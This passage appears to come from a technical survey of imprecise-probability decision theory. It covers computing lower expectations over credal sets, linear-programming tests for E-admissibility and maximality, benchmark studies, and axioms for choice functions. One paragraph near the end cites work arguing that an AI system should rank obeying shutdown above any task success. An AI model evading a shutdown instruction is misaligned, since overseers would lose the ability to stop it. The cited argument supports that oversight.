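A credal set defined by a few constraints can also have many vertices. If there are 20 states, each with a probability between 0.02 and 0.08, there are only 40 bounds but 184,756 vertices, because each vertex gives 0.08 to ten of the states and 0.02 to the other ten. We can still find an act's lower expectation easily, without checking every vertex, by giving 0.08 to the ten states in which the act does worst and 0.02 to the rest.

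Some applications need the vertices anyway. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025) compare image classifiers by turning their predictions into credal sets and measuring the distance from the correct answer to the nearest vertex. They generate vertices from orderings of the classes, and one of their datasets has 100 classes, which can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. They therefore use only some of the vertices, which they consider often sufficient and sometimes preferable.

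Such a shortcut is risky for decisions. Leaving out vertices narrows the credal set, while leaving out constraints widens it. An agent that follows interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility should therefore drop constraints instead of vertices if it wants to avoid wrongly rejecting an act.

### Partly known utilities

So far the utilities have been known exactly. If the agent is unsure of them too, an act's expected utility is

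π₁u₁ + π₂u₂ + … + πₘuₘ,

where both the probabilities and the utilities are unknown. This expression is *bilinear*: it is linear in the probabilities if we fix the utilities, and linear in the utilities if we fix the probabilities, but not linear in both together. Linear programming no longer applies directly, and a search for the minimum can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

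Jansen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the vertices of the credal set. For each probability measure π, let h(π) be the lowest expected utility of the act over all the utilities the agent has not ruled out. With the utilities fixed, expected utility is linear in π, so h is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave. A concave function on a polyhedral credal set takes its smallest value at a vertex, so the agent can set π equal to each vertex in turn, solve a linear program for the utilities, and take the smallest result. The upper expectation can be found the same way, with maximum in place of minimum.

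Jansen and Rodemann illustrate the method with job offers whose terms depend on which of four economic scenarios occurs. The agent again knows only that each scenario is at least as probable as the next. The first offer gives:

| Scenario | Salary | Benefits | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | all five | 1 |
| 2 | 2,700 | overtime premium, child care | u₂ |
| 3 | 2,300 | overtime premium, child care, training | u₃ |
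| 4 | 1,000 | none | 0 |

The agent prefers more pay and more benefits, so scenario 1 has the best result and scenario 4 the worst. It cannot rank the results in scenarios 2 and 3 against each other, because one has more pay and the other more benefits.

Suppose that u₂ and u₃ could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest expected utilities at the four vertices are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the offer's lower expectation is 1/4. Now suppose the agent also judges that moving from the worst result to the one in scenario 2 is at least as big an improvement as moving from there to the best. This judgement about strength of preference adds another linear constraint, u₂ ≥ 1 − u₂, or u₂ ≥ 1/2. The lowest expected utilities become 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 3/8, and the lower expectation rises to 3/8.

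The method needs a manageable number of vertices, as there are here. It also requires the constraints on the utilities to be separate from those on the probabilities. If the agent's judgements linked utilities to probabilities, the set of possible utilities would depend on the probability measure, and h might no longer be concave.

Strict preferences also pose a practical difficulty, because a linear program can require u(a) ≥ u(b) but cannot require u(a) > u(b) without a specified minimum gap. Jansen and colleagues therefore require a gap of at least δ, which they interpret as the smallest difference in utility that the agent can notice. A larger δ narrows the range of expected utilities. If the agent does not know its δ, they suggest raising δ until the chosen rule separates two acts, then asking whether the agent is willing to ignore utility differences smaller than that. If the agent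 is not willing, the comparison remains undecided.

### Curved and non-convex sets

Some credal sets are curved. Suppose an agent will toss the coin twice and knows that the tosses are independent given the bias p, which is between 0.28 and 0.70. Each p gives a probability measure on the four possible results, and together these measures form a curve. A bet that pays 1 if the two tosses differ has an expected utility of 2p(1 − p). This is 0.4032 at p = 0.28 and 0.42 at p = 0.70, but it reaches 0.5 at p = 0.5, so checking only the ends of the range would give an upper expectation of 0.42 instead of 0.5. Every point on the curve is a vertex of the smallest convex set that contains the curve, so no finite list of vertices describes that set exactly.

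Some sets without flat sides are still easy to handle. If the agent allows every measure within a distance r of some central measure p, and this ball does not extend beyond the possible probabilities, then

L(X) = E_p(X) − r‖X − X̄‖,

where X̄ is the plain average of the act's utilities and ‖ ‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. For an act that pays (1, 0, −1), with p = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and r = 0.1, the lower expectation is about −0.14. More generally, minimising expected utility over a convex set is a convex problem, and good algorithms exist for many of these.

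An agent can also approximate a curved convex set with two polyhedral sets, one inside it and one enclosing it. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, any act that survives under the inner set also survives under the true set, and any act ruled out under the outer set is also ruled out under the true set. If the same acts survive under both the inner and outer sets, those are exactly the acts that survive under the true set.

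Non-convex sets need more care. Quaeghebeur points out that independence produces them even if the agent's set of measures for each quantity is convex. If the two tosses use different coins, with biases p and q between 0.28 and 0.70, the set of joint measures is not convex. Lower and upper expectations are still easy to find, because expected utility is linear in each bias when the other is fixed, so the extremes occur when each bias is at an end of its range. The bet that the tosses differ now has an expected utility between 0.4032 and 0.588.

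Adding to a non-convex set all the weighted averages of its members does not change lower expectations or which acts are maximal, but it can change which acts are E-admissible, as it did in the example of the coin from one of two machines.

The most general fallback is to replace the credal set with a finite list of measures. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* bounds the resulting error. Suppose every measure in the set has a counterpart on the list, and vice versa, with the absolute differences in their probabilities adding up to at most δ. Suppose also that the agent rounds each act's utilities by at most a fraction ε of the gap between that act's best and worst results. Ignoring products of small errors, an act's expected utility then changes by at most (ε + δ) times that gap.

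For E-admissibility, the agent should allow for this error by keeping any act that comes within 2(ε + δ)R of the best under some measure on the list, where R is the largest gap between best and worst results for any act on the menu. This keeps every act that is truly E-admissible and excludes any act that falls short of the best by more than 4(ε + δ)R under every measure in the original set. The same bounds hold for maximality.

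For the coin, these guarantees require many values of p. The utilities are exact, so ε = 0, and the largest gap is 4.4, for act 6. Act 6 is never best, but at p = 0.70 it falls short by only 0.02. To be sure of excluding it, the agent needs 2δ × 4.4 to be less than 0.02. That takes about 185 evenly spaced values of p, whereas two linear constraints describe the same set exactly.

The upper bound on the number of measures grows rapidly with the number of states. For eight states and δ = 0.1, the bound given earlier was roughly six billion. Halving δ raises it to about 600 billion, while doubling the number of states instead raises it to about 2 × 10²¹. These are worst-case figures, and many problems have structure that reduces them. Checking maximality requires only the set's extreme points. If the set is polyhedral, these are its vertices, and no approximation is needed.

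The paper also suggests sampling measures from the credal set and recording the best act under each. Every act found this way is E-admissible, but the sample may miss some E-admissible acts. Act 1 is best on only about 8% of the coin's range of p, so ten values drawn uniformly at random would miss it about 44% of the time.

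## Which programs must be solved, and how much work do they take?

Computing a lower or upper expectation takes one linear program, so the work required by a decision rule depends mostly on how many programs must be solved. Suppose there are n acts and m states, and the credal set M consists of every measure π with aᵢ ≤ E_π(fᵢ) ≤ bᵢ for r functions fᵢ.

| Rule | Linear programs | On the coin (n = 6) |
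|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin or Γ-maximax | n | 6 |
| Interval dominance | 2n − 1 | 11 |
| Hurwicz rule | 2n | 12 |
| E-admissibility | n larger ones | 6 |
| Maximality | up to n² − n | 30 |
| Minimax regret | n² − n | 30 |

Minimax regret requires solving a program for every ordered pair of acts because the maximum regret of an act X is the largest value of U(Y − X) over the other acts Y. The programs for E-admissibility are larger than the others because each one includes all the competing acts at once.

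### Interval dominance as a filter

Interval dominance requires solving n programs for the lower expectations but only n − 1 for the upper ones, because the act with the highest lower expectation is never eliminated.

An agent that wants the maximal or E-admissible acts can apply interval dominance first without changing the result, because for every act this step removes, some remaining act is better under every measure.

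The filter can save a lot of work. If it reduces a menu of 100 acts to 20, the pairwise comparisons for maximality fall from 9,900 to 380. The filter itself takes 199 programs. In the coin example, it removes only act 4. That takes 11 programs and reduces the comparisons from 30 to 20, for a total of 31, one more than without the filter.

### Testing an act for E-admissibility

Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information and general ambiguity*, fix an act X and search the credal set for a measure under which no rival does better. Their program is to maximise z subject to

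- Σₛ π(s)X(s) ≥ Σₛ π(s)Y(s) for every rival Y;
- aᵢ ≤ Σₛ π(s)fᵢ(s) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, r;
- Σₛ π(s) = z, z ≤ 1, and π(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.

X is E-admissible exactly when the maximum is 1, because π is then a probability measure in M that makes X best. The variable z is only a technical device, and we can instead fix it at 1 and check whether the constraints have a solution. Either way, each act needs one program with about m variables and r + n constraints. Troffaes notes that Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos independently proposed a similar algorithm.

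For act 3 on the coin, with z = 1 and p the probability of heads, the constraints are:

| Rival | Act 3 is at least as good when |
|---|---|
| Act 1 | p ≤ 0.667 |
| Act 2 | p ≥ 0.4 |
| Act 4 | p ≥ 0.286 |
| Act 5 | p ≥ 0.35 |
| Act 6 | p ≤ 0.676 |

Every p from 0.4 to 2/3 satisfies all five, and this interval lies within the credal set, so act 3 passes.

Act 5 fails because two of its constraints conflict. It is at least as good as act 2 only if 2.35 ≥ 4 − 4p, and at least as good as act 3 only if 2.35 ≥ 2 + p. If we multiply the first inequality by 0.2 and the second by 0.8 and add them, the terms in p cancel, leaving 2.35 ≥ 2.40. This is false, so no p satisfies both constraints.

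The weights 0.2 and 0.8 are the chances in Troffaes's mixture of acts 2 and 3, which yields 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. By linear programming duality, the weights that prove a failure always give the chances for a better mixture, so a solver that reports these weights also provides a better alternative for an agent who can randomise.

An agent that already has a list of the vertices should still use the full program, because an E-admissible act may be best only at measures between the vertices, as act 3 is. The shortcut that Utkin and Augustin mention in a footnote for such agents would miss this kind of act, because it describes the set of measures that support an act as all the weighted averages of the vertices at which the act is best.

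### Testing an act for maximality

The pairwise method computes L(Y − X) for each ordered pair of acts and rejects X if the result is positive for any Y. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) compares two ways to avoid solving some of the programs this requires.

An older algorithm by Troffaes and Robert Hable drops an act from all later comparisons as soon as another act eliminates it. If we take the coin's acts in order from 1 to 6, this reduces the number of programs from 30 to 24.

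The study's new algorithm first finds any one measure in the credal set and sorts the acts by their expected utility under it. The top act is E-admissible, and therefore maximal, without further testing. Each of the others needs comparing only with the acts above it, because an act that is worse under this measure cannot be better under all of them. At p = 0.49, the order from the top is 3, 5, 2, 1, 6, 4. We start with the lowest act and compare each act with those above it, from the top down:

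| Act | Compared with | Result | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 5 | act 5 eliminates it | 2 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 2, 1 | act 1 eliminates it | 4 |
| 1 | 3, 5, 2 | maximal | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | maximal | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | maximal | 1 |

This takes 12 programs, plus the work of finding the first measure. In general, the sorted method needs at most half of the n² − n comparisons, and only n − 1 if a single act is maximal.

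The agent can also stop many of these programs early, because it needs only the sign of L(Y − X), not its value. If the solver finds a measure in the set under which Y is no better than X, then Y cannot eliminate X. When we compare act 5 with act 1, for instance, the solver can stop at p = 0.60, where act 1 is ahead by 0.05, without going on to p = 0.70, where its lead is 0.45. In the other direction, the solver can stop as soon as the dual program yields a positive lower bound on L(Y − X), because Y then eliminates X. (The study's explanation of early stopping has these two verdicts the wrong way round, but its algorithms have them right.)

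Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer (2017), in *Decision Theory Meets Linear Optimization (Beyond Computation)*, test an act X with a single larger program instead. For each rival, the program has a separate measure, which must belong to the credal set and make X at least as good as that rival. X is maximal if all these measures exist. Testing the whole menu then takes n programs, but each has nm variables and n(r + 3) constraints. The constraint count comes from Jansen (2018), *Some Contributions to Decision Making in Complex Information Settings with Imprecise Probabilities*. With n = 256 acts, m = 64 states and r = 16 bounded functions, each program has 16,384 variables and 4,864 constraints, compared with 64 variables and 18 constraints for a pairwise program.

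For plain maximality, combining everything into one program gains little, since the measure for each rival can be chosen independently. The combined program is useful when the agent wants to restrict how the measures relate to each other. The rule between maximality and E-admissibility, which allows the supporting measures to differ by no more than a tolerance, can be implemented by adding linear constraints to this program. The pairwise method cannot impose such a limit, because it finds each measure in a separate program.

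### What the benchmarks found

To test the methods fairly, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado needed menus in which they knew how many acts each rule would keep. They drew the utilities at random between 0 and 1, then subtracted a constant from each act to place it in the category they wanted. The coin shows how this works. Suppose act 3 is already on the menu and we want to add a version of act 1 with the same amount subtracted from both payoffs:

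- if we subtract up to 0.10, the new act is maximal;
- if we subtract more than 0.10 but no more than 0.52, maximality rejects it but interval dominance keeps it;
- if we subtract more than 0.52, both rules reject it.

(We could also add to the payoffs, but adding more than 1.16 would eliminate act 3.)

The menus had 16, 64 or 256 acts, with 4 or 64 states and 4, 16 or 64 bounds on the credal set. For each menu size, the researchers tried ten combinations of how many acts were maximal and how many survived interval dominance, and averaged the running times over 100 random menus. They did not test larger problems because generating them took too much computation.

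For the pairwise methods, the researchers used a *primal-dual interior-point* solver. It improves a solution to the program and a solution to its dual together, so it can use both reasons for stopping early. All the comparisons share one credal set, so a single measure in it can be the starting point for every program. The larger program cannot use these improvements, and the researchers ran it with a standard version of the same solver. They also tried the simplex method on it, but this was still slower than the pairwise methods.

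Both pairwise methods were an order of magnitude faster than the larger program. The sorted method was the fastest in every test, and its advantage was clearest when only one act was maximal. When many acts were maximal, it was only slightly faster than the older method, although it can need half as many programs. This is probably because the comparisons it skips take very little computation. In those comparisons, the lower-ranked act is no better under the shared starting measure, so the solver can stop immediately.

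The results also show that the earlier advice to filter with interval dominance first does not suit every method. The filter sped up the larger program, especially when it removed many acts, but it slowed both pairwise methods. The sorted method can often eliminate a poor act with one program that stops early, so the filter may save little work. The researchers note that a faster implementation of the filter might change this result.

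A second study, *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021), applied the same ideas to rules that need only one or two expectations per act. For Γ-maximin, an act's expectation under any measure in the credal set is an upper bound on its lower expectation. If that bound is below the best lower expectation found so far, the solver can move on to the next act. Sorting the acts first makes it likely that the solver finds a high lower expectation early. The tests for Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax had up to 1,024 acts and 1,024 states, with 1,000 random problems of each size.

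The new methods were faster when the credal set had no more bounds than there were acts and states. When it had many more, the standard method was faster because the new methods took too long to find a starting point. For interval dominance, the fastest method in most tests first computed the highest lower expectation exactly and then compared the acts with it. Trying to eliminate acts before computing it took more work overall.

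These studies support sorting and early stopping on problems of moderate size, but they used random utilities and bounds, which may not resemble those in a real application. An agent whose credal set has a simple structure, such as one vertex per state, may not need a solver.

### Limiting how many acts survive

Even a fast method can leave the agent with a long list of maximal acts. In *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) propose rules that return at most k acts, where the agent chooses k in advance. These rules use the same upper expectations U(Y − X) as minimax regret, and reduce to it when k = 1.

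In the simpler version, the agent looks for a set of k acts containing one good representative, an act that falls short of every act outside the set by as little as possible. In the coin example with k = 2, the answer is acts 2 and 3. Act 3 is the representative because it falls short of acts 1, 4, 5 and 6 by at most 0.10. Act 2 could be better than act 3 by 0.60, but it is in the set, so that shortfall doesn't count. After computing the n² − n upper expectations, the agent only has to sort them. The set always contains at least one maximal act, but it may also contain non-maximal ones.

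In the other version, each act outside the set can be compared with a different member of the set. This version selects the same two acts in the coin example, but the algorithm in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* may have to search all sets of k acts, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 acts from 100.

### Γ-maximin with randomised acts

If the agent can randomise, Γ-maximin has infinitely many acts to choose from, but one linear program is enough to find the best. Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the chances of taking acts X₁, …, Xₙ. With a list of vertices, the program is to maximise G subject to

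G ≤ λ₁E_v(X₁) + … + λₙE_v(Xₙ) for every vertex v,

where the chances are at least 0 and sum to 1. On the coin there are two vertices, and the solution is the same mixture of acts 2 and 3 that beats act 5, with G = 2.40 instead of act 5's 2.35.

When there are too many vertices to list, Utkin and Augustin use the dual description of a lower expectation as the value of a package of bets. The agent searches for the mixture and the package together, subject to the mixture paying at least as much as the package in every state. This program has n + 2r + 1 variables and about m constraints, regardless of how many vertices the credal set has. For the coin, the package is a sure payment of 2.40.

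The dual of the whole program has a meaning of its own. It is to minimise W subject to

W ≥ E_π(X) for every act X on the menu, with π in M.

Its solution is a *least favourable* measure, which makes the expected utility of the best act on the menu as low as possible. In the coin example, this is p = 0.4, where acts 2 and 3 tie at 2.40. Each program's solution confirms that the other is optimal, because the mixture guarantees 2.40 and no act, randomised or not, has an expected utility above 2.40 at p = 0.4.

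The two programs are the two sides of the game against nature: the agent chooses the chances in one, and nature chooses a measure in the other. Jansen and colleagues give a small example in which the agent chooses a row and the opponent a column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 30 | 5 |

The agent can guarantee 10 by choosing row 1. Choosing the row by tossing a fair coin raises the guarantee to 12.5. The best mixture, which picks row 1 with probability 5/7, guarantees about 15.7, and the opponent can hold the agent to that amount by choosing column 1 with probability 3/7.

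Jansen uses the least favourable measure to show when randomising is pointless. An optimal mixture can include only acts that are best under that measure. If there is just one such act, the agent should choose it outright. Suppose we know the coin's p is between 0.45 and 0.60. The least favourable value is now 0.45, where only act 3 is best, so no mixture can improve on act 3's guarantee of 2.45. With the original range, acts 2 and 3 tie at p = 0.4, and mixing them helps. But mixing does not always help when acts tie. If the menu also contained a sure payment of 2.40, the agent could get the mixture's guarantee without randomising.

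The benefit of randomising also depends on when nature moves. The guarantee of 2.40 assumes that nature chooses p without seeing which act the agent draws. If nature could see the draw, it would choose p = 0.70 against act 2 and p = 0.28 against act 3. The agent would then average only 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.8 × 2.28 = 2.064, and would do better with act 5. A real coin has a fixed bias that does not respond to the draw, so the first assumption fits it better. But the guarantee is an average over the draw, and if the agent draws act 2, the lower expectation of that act is only 1.20.

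The Hurwicz rule is harder to apply to randomised acts. The rule gives weight to the upper expectation, and the vertex at which a mixture reaches it depends on the mixture. Utkin and Augustin therefore solve one program for each vertex, using the expectation at that vertex in place of the upper expectation, and keep the best result. Their example has three states, numbered 1 to 3. An expert judges that the mean is at most 2 and that state 3 has a probability of at most 0.3, which gives four vertices. The two acts have payoffs (6, 3, 1) and (2, 7, 4). With a weight of 0.6 on the lower expectation, the acts score 4.2 and 4.0 on their own, while the best mixture chooses the first act with probability 8/9 and scores about 4.29.

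### E-admissibility with randomised acts

If randomised acts are allowed, the same n programs still find which of the original acts are E-admissible, because no mixture can eliminate an E-admissible act. They also find which of the original acts remain maximal, since E-admissibility and maximality coincide once every mixture is available. The agent therefore doesn't have to check maximality by comparing each act with infinitely many mixtures one by one, which would be impossible.

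Listing all the E-admissible randomised acts takes more work. Utkin and Augustin test sets of acts to see whether a single measure makes every act in the set best. If a set fails, every larger set that contains it fails too. In the coin example, six programs test the acts individually, and three more test acts 1, 2 and 3 in pairs. Acts 1 and 2 fail as a pair, so all three together must fail too, and nine programs are enough.

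Troffaes puts the worst case at n! programs, but n acts have only 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. For six acts, that is 63 instead of 720. The number of subsets still roughly doubles with each additional act and exceeds a billion at 30 acts. An agent that needs only one optimal act for each measure can avoid this search, because the E-admissible acts on the original menu already include one for every measure.

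## Which axioms must a choice function satisfy to come from a credal set?

Suppose we know which acts an agent rejects from each menu, but not what it believes. Its choices come from a credal set if some set of measures would lead to exactly those rejections under a rule such as E-admissibility or maximality. Axioms for choice functions give the conditions under which such a set exists. An agent can also use them to choose between the rules, by considering which axioms it is prepared to accept.

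### Contraction and expansion

Two conditions mentioned earlier, which Sen calls alpha and gamma, compare choices across menus:

- *Contraction:* if the agent keeps an act on a large menu, it also keeps that act on any smaller menu that contains it.
- *Expansion:* if the agent keeps an act on each of two menus, it also keeps that act on the menu that combines them.

Three acts from the coin example show how the rules differ. Act 2 pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, act 3 pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and act 5 pays 2.35 for certain. The probability of heads, p, is again between 0.28 and 0.70. The table lists the acts that survive on each menu.

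| Rule | 2 and 5 | 3 and 5 | 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 5 | Contraction | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 | yes | yes |
| Maximality | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 | yes | yes |
| Γ-maximin | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | yes | yes |
| E-admissibility | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | yes | no |
| Levi's two-stage rule | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | no | no |
| Minimax regret | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | no | no |

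Interval dominance, maximality and Γ-maximin satisfy both contraction and expansion on every menu, because an act survives under these rules unless a single rival eliminates it. E-admissibility satisfies contraction because a measure that makes an act best on a menu also makes it best on any subset of that menu containing the act. It fails expansion because act 5 survives against act 2 alone and against act 3 alone, but not when both are on the menu.

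If a choice function satisfies contraction and expansion, its choices from pairs determine all its other choices. By contraction, an act chosen from a menu is also chosen from every pair it forms with another act on that menu. Conversely, if an act is chosen from each of these pairs, we can combine the pairs one at a time, and by expansion the act is chosen from the full menu. E-admissibility fails expansion, so no pairwise preference can reproduce it.

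*Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2009) shows that pairwise choices don't determine choices from larger menus. Suppose an agent can choose between the two earlier bets, which pay 10 in different states, and a sure payment of either 4 or 5. The probability of the first state is between 0.3 and 0.8. Under E-admissibility, the agent keeps both acts on every two-act menu, whether the sure payment is 4 or 5. On the three-act menu, the agent rejects a sure 4 but keeps a sure 5, which ties with both bets when the first state has probability 0.5. Levi calls an act like the sure 4 "second worst" to distinguish it from a genuine second best.

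Contraction seems hard to reject. Bradley describes a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak after hearing that the fish has run out. The switch could make sense if the lack of fish gave the diner new evidence about the kitchen, but then the diner's beliefs would have changed as well as the menu.

A stronger condition, which Sen calls beta, holds for single priors but not for credal sets. If new acts eliminate one act the agent had kept, they must eliminate every act it had kept. An agent with a single prior satisfies this because the acts it keeps have equal expected utility. In the coin example, maximality keeps acts 1 and 2 when they are the only options. Adding a version of act 1 that pays 0.1 more in each state eliminates act 1 but not act 2. Bradley doesn't consider this a flaw, because acts can be good in different ways. He compares it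 to an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which one racing car is faster and wins a two-car race, but another is more manoeuvrable and wins when there are other cars on the track.

### Axioms for E-admissibility

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give axioms for E-admissibility. As in Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an act yields a lottery with known chances in each state. The prizes include a best one, with utility 1, and a worst one, with utility 0. In plain words, the axioms are:

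- *Contraction*, as above. Equivalently, adding acts to a menu never rescues a rejected act.
- *Deletion:* removing rejected acts from a menu never rescues another rejected act.
- *Independence:* mixing every act on a menu with the same further act, in the same proportion, does not change which ones the agent rejects.
- *Mixing:* if the agent would reject an act when every randomised act was available, it also rejects that act when they are not.
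- *Continuity:* suppose the agent rejects everything in menu Bₙ when menu Aₙ is also available, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and these menus converge to B and A. If it rejects everything in A when a menu N is available, it also rejects everything in B when N is available. A companion condition covers the case where N is the worse menu.
- *Dominance:* replacing an act with one that is at least as good in every state never rescues another rejected act. Nor does removing an act when the menu contains one that is at least as good in every state.

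E-admissibility satisfies all of these axioms for any set of probability measures. To prove a converse, Seidenfeld and colleagues first show that every act the agent keeps is best under some measure. If an act is not best under any measure, some randomised act is better in every state. Independence and dominance imply that the agent rejects the first act when the randomised act is the only alternative. Contraction then implies that the agent rejects the first act from the menu that contains every randomised act, and mixing implies that the agent rejects it from the original menu.

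This does not yet show which measures belong to the agent's set. For that, the proof uses a special test menu for each measure. To test whether p = 0.4 belongs to the set for the coin, we offer

- a sure payment of 0.4;
- a bet that pays 1 on heads;
- a bet that pays 2/3 on tails.

All three options are worth 0.4 at p = 0.4. If p is higher, the bet on heads is better than the sure payment, and if p is lower, the bet on tails is better. So the sure payment is E-admissible exactly when the credal set contains p = 0.4.

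Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if the agent keeps every act on a larger version of the test menu, then on any menu it keeps every act that maximizes expected utility under the measure being tested. Independence lets them mix the best or worst prize into any menu until its best acts have the same expected utility as the best acts on the test menu. They then use dominance and contraction to infer what the agent keeps on that menu from what it keeps on the test menu.

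The last step of the argument uses continuity to find, for each act the agent keeps, a measure that passes the test and makes the act best. This measure lies at the edge of a set of candidates. If the candidate sets include an edge point, an ordinary set of probabilities with a common utility is enough to represent the choices. If a set includes none of its edge points, the theorem still represents the choices by pairs of probabilities and utilities, but a prize's utility may vary slightly from state to state. For any ε > 0, some pair limits this variation to ε across states with a total probability of at least 1 − ε.

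An agent could refuse some of these axioms. Γ-maximin violates independence, and an agent that values hedging has a reason to violate it too. Maximality violates mixing, and an agent that can't randomise may see no reason to consider mixtures. Levi's rule and minimax regret violate deletion, because removing the rejected act 2 from the coin menu changes which of acts 3 and 5 they choose. Dominance is the hardest axiom to refuse if the utilities include everything the agent cares about.

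### Mixing or pairwise choice

De Bock takes the utilities as given, which avoids the complication of state-dependent utilities, and characterises both E-admissibility and maximality. On this account, an agent that rejects an act is convinced that some other act on the menu is better, meaning the agent would pay a positive price to swap. The agent need not know which act is better or what price it would pay.

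This interpretation leads to several requirements. One is that only the differences between acts matter, so adding the same payoffs to every act on a menu leaves the choice unchanged. Γ-maximin violates this requirement. It prefers act 5 to act 2, but if the agent already holds act 1, which pays 4 on heads, adding act 2 gives a sure total of 4, while adding act 5 gives a total whose lower expectation is 3.47, so the agent now prefers act 2.

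The other requirements concern menus that, in the agent's view, contain something better than doing nothing:

- a menu with a sure gain is such a menu, but doing nothing is not better than itself;
- adding acts to such a menu gives another one;
- if two menus each contain something better than nothing, so does the menu of sums that pair each act from one with each act from the other, in any positive proportions.

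De Bock proves that these requirements, together with a continuity condition, hold exactly when the choices come from a set of lower expectations. Each lower expectation corresponds to a closed, convex credal set, and the agent keeps an act if it is maximal under at least one of these credal sets. This rule reduces to E-admissibility when each credal set contains a single measure, and to maximality when there is only one credal set.

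Adding the mixing axiom reduces every credal set in the collection to a single measure. To see why, suppose the agent in the coin example can buy a bet that pays 1 on heads for 0.28, sell the same bet for 0.70, or do neither. Buying has zero expected gain at p = 0.28 and selling has zero expected gain at p = 0.70, so maximality permits doing neither. But buying and selling together gain 0.42 for certain, so an agent that tosses a separate fair coin to choose between them gains 0.21 on average in each state. Mixing therefore requires the agent to rule out doing neither. E-admissibility also rules it out, because buying or selling has a positive expected gain at every p in the range. Any credal set with more than one measure allows an example like this.

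To obtain maximality, De Bock replaces mixing with the axiom that an act is chosen from a menu exactly when it is chosen in a pairwise comparison with each other act on the menu. For each of those other acts, there is then a measure under which the chosen act is at least as good. The hard part of the proof is showing that all these measures belong to the same set.

An agent that accepts mixing, pairwise choice and the other axioms must have a single probability measure, because any two measures disagree about the price of some bet, and the agent can then face the same three options as in the coin example. Allowing several measures while keeping the rest of the axioms therefore requires giving up mixing or pairwise choice. Pairwise choice is easier to give up when the agent can randomise.

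### What continuity requires

De Bock's continuity condition, also called the Archimedean condition, is based on the principle that an act better than doing nothing must remain better after some small fee. If an agent preferred an act to doing nothing but would pay no positive price for it, the act's lower expectation, read as a buying price, would be zero, the same as for doing nothing, so expected utilities could not represent the preference.

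When the principle is extended to menus, it should not require one fee to work for the whole menu. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin is unfair, but does not know by how much or in which direction. It can bet 1 on heads or 1 on tails at even odds. One of these bets must be better than nothing, so the agent rejects doing nothing. But for any fixed fee, both bets would be unprofitable after the fee if the coin were close enough to fair. Requiring a single fee would therefore rule out the belief that the coin is unfair. De Bock's weaker condition requires only that some fee exists, even if the agent does not know it. The agent has to accept a conclusion only if it would follow whatever the fees were.

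The stronger condition also holds for a polyhedral credal set. If every measure in the set makes some act on the menu better than nothing, the best act's margin over nothing has a minimum above zero, because the set is closed. Under every measure, some act is therefore still better than nothing after a fee of half that minimum.

An agent that gives one goal absolute priority over another could reasonably reject the continuity axiom. Ordinary numerical utilities cannot express such a priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an AI system should give obeying a shutdown instruction this kind of priority over its task, so that no amount of success at the task could compensate for evading the instruction.

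### Should a credal set be convex?

Pairwise choices are the same for a set of measures and its convex hull (the set of all weighted averages of its members), but E-admissible choices from larger menus can differ, as they did for the coin from one of two machines. On the test menu for p = 0.4, an agent that knows p is either 0.28 or 0.70 rejects the sure 0.4, while an agent whose credal set is the whole interval from 0.28 to 0.70 keeps it. Every measure has a test menu, so any two different sets of measures lead to different choices on some menu.

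Seidenfeld and colleagues argue that a credal set need not be convex, using an example with two medical experts. Treatment 1 works if the patient has no allergy, and treatment 2 works if the patient has one. A third plan uses treatment 1 if the weather is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny, at a cost of 0.01. Expert 1 assigns a probability of 0.4 to an allergy and 0.2 to sunshine, while expert 2 assigns 0.6 and 0.8. Both consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy.

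| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Decide by the weather | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would decide by the weather, so E-admissibility rejects that plan if the set contains only their two measures. The plan becomes E-admissible if the set also contains the equal average of the two, under which sunny weather raises the probability of an allergy from 0.5 to 0.56. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that requiring convexity loses something on which the experts agree. They acknowledge that Levi, who requires convexity, sees the example differently.

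The example is a less decisive objection to convexity if one of the experts is right about both matters. Sunshine is then evidence for expert 2, and so for an allergy, which gives an agent that does not know which expert to trust a reason to consider the weather. The objection is stronger if an expert's skill at forecasting has no bearing on their medical judgement. The agent should then also allow the two measures that combine one expert's view of the allergy with the other's view of the weather. Deciding by the weather is worth only 0.43 under each of these measures and 0.49 under an equal average of all four, which is less than either treatment is worth under that average. Yet the plan remains E-admissible, because the convex hull still contains the average of the original two measures.

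An agent that mainly wants to avoid wrongly rejecting an act can still safely take the convex hull. Under E-admissibility, though, it may then keep acts that it had good reason to reject.

### Extending a few rejections to new menus

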